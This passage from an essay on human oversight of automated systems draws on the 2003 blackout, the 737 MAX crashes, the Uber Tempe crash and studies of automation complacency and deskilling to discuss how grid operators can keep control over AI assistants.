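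NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), the industry's own investigation, rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause and attributes the blackout to people's decisions and failures to act. NERC was not neutral, since it was responsible for the industry's reliability rules and the Task Force had found some of them too vague, but its conclusion fits the evidence. The silent alarms explain why the operators did nothing at 15:05, but not why they had no quick, practised way to shed demand at 15:45.

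### A function the pilots had not heard of

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157. Both aircraft had a function called MCAS, which automatically lowered the nose when a sensor indicated it was too high. The Los Angeles Times (2019) reported that MCAS relied on a single sensor on the Lion Air flight, and that this sensor gave false readings. The head of the Indonesian investigation said that the flight manual and crew training "did not include information about MCAS", according to PBS.

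This is the strongest of the three cases for transparency, because pilots can hardly prepare for the failure of a function they have never heard of. They needed to know that the function existed, how to recognise that it had gone wrong and how to switch it off, but not how it calculated each movement.

The Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) notes their conclusion that Boeing was the catalyst but that the accident would not have happened without the other factors. One of those factors was maintenance. The Phnom Penh Post reported that the airline's crews did not catch that the sensor was miscalibrated, even though the plane had also had control problems on its previous flight. The investigators also judged the design of MCAS inadequate. Comparing two sensors might have protected a crew that knew nothing about MCAS.

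Pilots had more information by the time of the Ethiopian crash, because Boeing had told airlines in November 2018 how to cut power to the motor that MCAS used to move the horizontal tail. According to the April 2019 preliminary report by Ethiopia's accident investigators, the crew did cut the power but then could not move the tail by hand. The flight data show that the motor later ran again and MCAS lowered the nose once more. The crew knew enough to try the recommended remedy, but it did not give them control of the aircraft.

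### A safety driver who looked away

The third case is closer to the oversight of AI. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. The employee was looking down towards a phone until about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

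The car was travelling at 45 miles per hour, or 20 metres per second. If hard braking slows it by 7 metres per second every second, it needs about 29 metres to stop, so braking has to start 1.4 seconds before impact. Noticing the danger and moving a foot to the brake might take another 1.5 seconds. By this rough calculation, a driver had to see the woman about three seconds before impact to stop in time. Seeing her one second before impact was far too late, but someone watching the road would probably have seen her early enough. The NTSB likewise found that an attentive driver would likely have had enough time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

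It also ruled out the driver's knowledge of the automated system as a factor. A better explanation of how the car classified objects would not have helped someone who was not looking. A warning sound might have helped, but Uber had switched off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking without fully replacing them. Uber's own system was designed not to brake hard once a crash was unavoidable, and relied on the driver instead.

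The investigators called the driver's long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop watching a machine that seems to be working well. *Death By Uber 4*, a critique by Green, a human-factors consultant, cites 72 routine completions of the test route and calls the loss of vigilance inevitable. "Inevitable" may be too strong, because some safety drivers do keep their eyes on the road. But a company that relies on someone to stay alert through dozens of uneventful trips should expect lapses and have safeguards in place for when they happen.

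### Skills that fade

Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist who studied industrial process control, argued in *Ironies of Automation* that designers automate what they can and leave people the rest, including the job of taking over when the automation fails. Those moments are the hardest and demand more skill than before, but skill fades without use, and the automation has taken away the daily practice. Bainbridge also warned that the first overseers of an automated plant are former manual operators, who rely on skills that later generations will not have. A grid company that introduces an AI assistant today may have good oversight for ten years and then lose it as its senior operators retire.

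Bainbridge also pointed out that if a company uses a computer because it can weigh more factors than a person in the time available, no person can check its reasoning in that time. The operator can only judge whether the result is acceptable. An N−1 check does roughly this, but the operator still needs the skill to find another remedy when a result is unacceptable.

Researchers call the loss of readiness the out-of-the-loop problem, and Endsley's automation conundrum is one account of it. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) examined 18 experiments for this effect. The more of a task the automation did, the better people performed while it worked and the worse they performed when it failed. Their situation awareness also declined. The harm was most likely when the automation selected actions as well as gathering and analysing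 information. A forecasting tool should therefore reduce an operator's readiness less than an assistant that recommends switching operations.

These experiments mostly used simplified tasks, and they predate current AI. Jamieson and Skraaning found no such decline in their data from licensed nuclear operators. The effect is well supported in the laboratory, but its size among experienced professionals is uncertain.

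Later evidence suggests that some skills fade faster than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the plane by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. A grid operator's work consists largely of mental tasks like these.

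There is some evidence from medicine that using AI can erode specialists' skills. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres before and after they introduced AI to help doctors find precancerous growths. Doctors found such growths in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the change and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. This was not a controlled experiment, and other changes, such as in the mix of patients, may explain part of the drop. If the AI did cause the drop, experienced specialists can lose some of their skill within months.

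A very reliable assistant gives operators few chances to practise solving real problems themselves. If a control room deals with ten overloads a week and its assistant gives bad advice on one in 200, the room gets one bad recommendation every 20 weeks on average. If five operators share the work equally, each has to find a remedy without good advice about once every two years. Regular simulator sessions without the assistant would help, as would shifts on which operators plan the switching themselves and then compare their plan with the assistant's. EU rules already require grid companies to train control-room staff, but a certificate earned before the assistant was introduced is weak evidence of what an operator can still do without it.

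### Blame without control

If a company formally keeps a person in charge but fails to provide the time, controls or practice to intervene, that person may still take the blame. Elish (2019) calls this a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human operator in an automated system may similarly absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. For example, many people blamed the operators for the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, although a light in the control room had suggested that a valve was closed when it was stuck open.

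The redispatch case could produce such a zone. Suppose company policy requires the operator to check at least one alternative before accepting the assistant's plan. Reading the recommendation and checking two plans takes six minutes, but the operator has only five. If the operator approves a faulty plan without checking an alternative and a blackout follows, the log will record that a person made the decision and broke company policy.

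Tempe is a less clear case. The safety driver had a working brake, and investigators thought she probably had enough time to use it. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that the company was not criminally liable, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and was sentenced to probation. The NTSB, which does not assign blame, named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety culture among the contributing factors. Green considers this ranking inexplicable because the loss of vigilance was so predictable. The driver could have kept her eyes on the road, so she was not simply a scapegoat. But Uber decided how she would work and which backups she would have, and it was much better placed to prevent another crash.

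Overseers' sense of responsibility can also weaken when a system leaves them little to decide. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 online participants watch ten videos of an autonomous delivery drone. In each video, the drone ran into a problem such as bad weather or a broken camera, and participants had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. A simulated AI greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, so participants could choose from six, four, two or only one, depending on their group. The right action was always available in the first nine videos, but in the last, every action led to a crash.

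People who could select only one action made the best and fastest decisions. They also felt less responsible for the crash than people in the other groups, and tended to feel that they had caused less and known less. Accuracy and felt responsibility did not differ significantly among people with two, four or six actions.

The accuracy result is unsurprising, since participants in the one-action group could do well by clicking the only action the AI had left them. It also depends on the AI never removing the right answer. The result on responsibility matters more for control rooms, where an assistant may also present one plan and a button to accept it. Participants could reject everything, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, presumably because doing nothing would not save the drone. A grid operator is in the same position when the only alternative to a doubtful plan is an overload.

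Offering two plans might preserve the operator's sense of responsibility, but it would not guarantee good oversight. Faas and colleagues point out that designers could be tempted to add a choice that makes no difference. If the assistant has already discarded the only safe plan, an operator who picks one of the remaining two will feel responsible even though neither was safe. The experiment also measured how responsible volunteers felt in a simulation, not how responsible they were.

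### The overseer's job

Companies often create the overseer's role by taking away most of someone's previous job. The workshops in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) put twelve people in a similar position. The participants came from psychology and computer science and had experience marking student tests, but in the workshops they oversaw an AI that did the marking. They had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or about 15 seconds for each.

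Most of them began by re-marking every answer and comparing their result with the AI's. They found this inefficient and frustrating, and some felt useless, bored or tired. Afterwards they suggested concentrating on selected cases, such as unusual answers or students just below the pass mark. When they designed their own screens, two of the four groups left out the accept and reject buttons for individual tests, because checking each one drew them back into marking. Another idea was to separate finding errors from correcting them.

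Participants also wanted to know how confident the AI was, where it was weak and how it reached its marks. One thought that more information about the system would have made it easier to switch from marking to overseeing. Explanations may therefore help people understand their job, even when they don't expose a particular error. The study recorded participants' experiences and wishes but did not measure how many of the AI's mistakes they caught.

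Some of these ideas would be risky in a control room. A grid operator who approves each switching action needs the accept and reject buttons, and can't leave most recommendations unchecked if any of them could start a blackout. Redoing some of the AI's work may be tedious, but it keeps operators able to do that work themselves. A company could select a few recommendations each week for operators to work out from scratch, and let software run the routine checks on every recommendation. Participants' wish to talk to other overseers is easier to meet. Such conversations require little more than a shared break, and resemble the way UK air traffic controllers swap tips about their tools.

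Mussi and colleagues propose making the operator a "director" who gives instructions to one or more AI agents, rather than a passive supervisor. For example, a grid operator might decide to relieve the northern lines first and keep one substation untouched, then leave the agents to work out the switching. The operator would have to understand the grid to give sensible instructions, and would already have a view of the problem when the plan came back. Mussi and colleagues have not tested this proposal. A fair test would run for months and end with an AI failure, to see whether directors recover the grid faster than operators who have only been watching.
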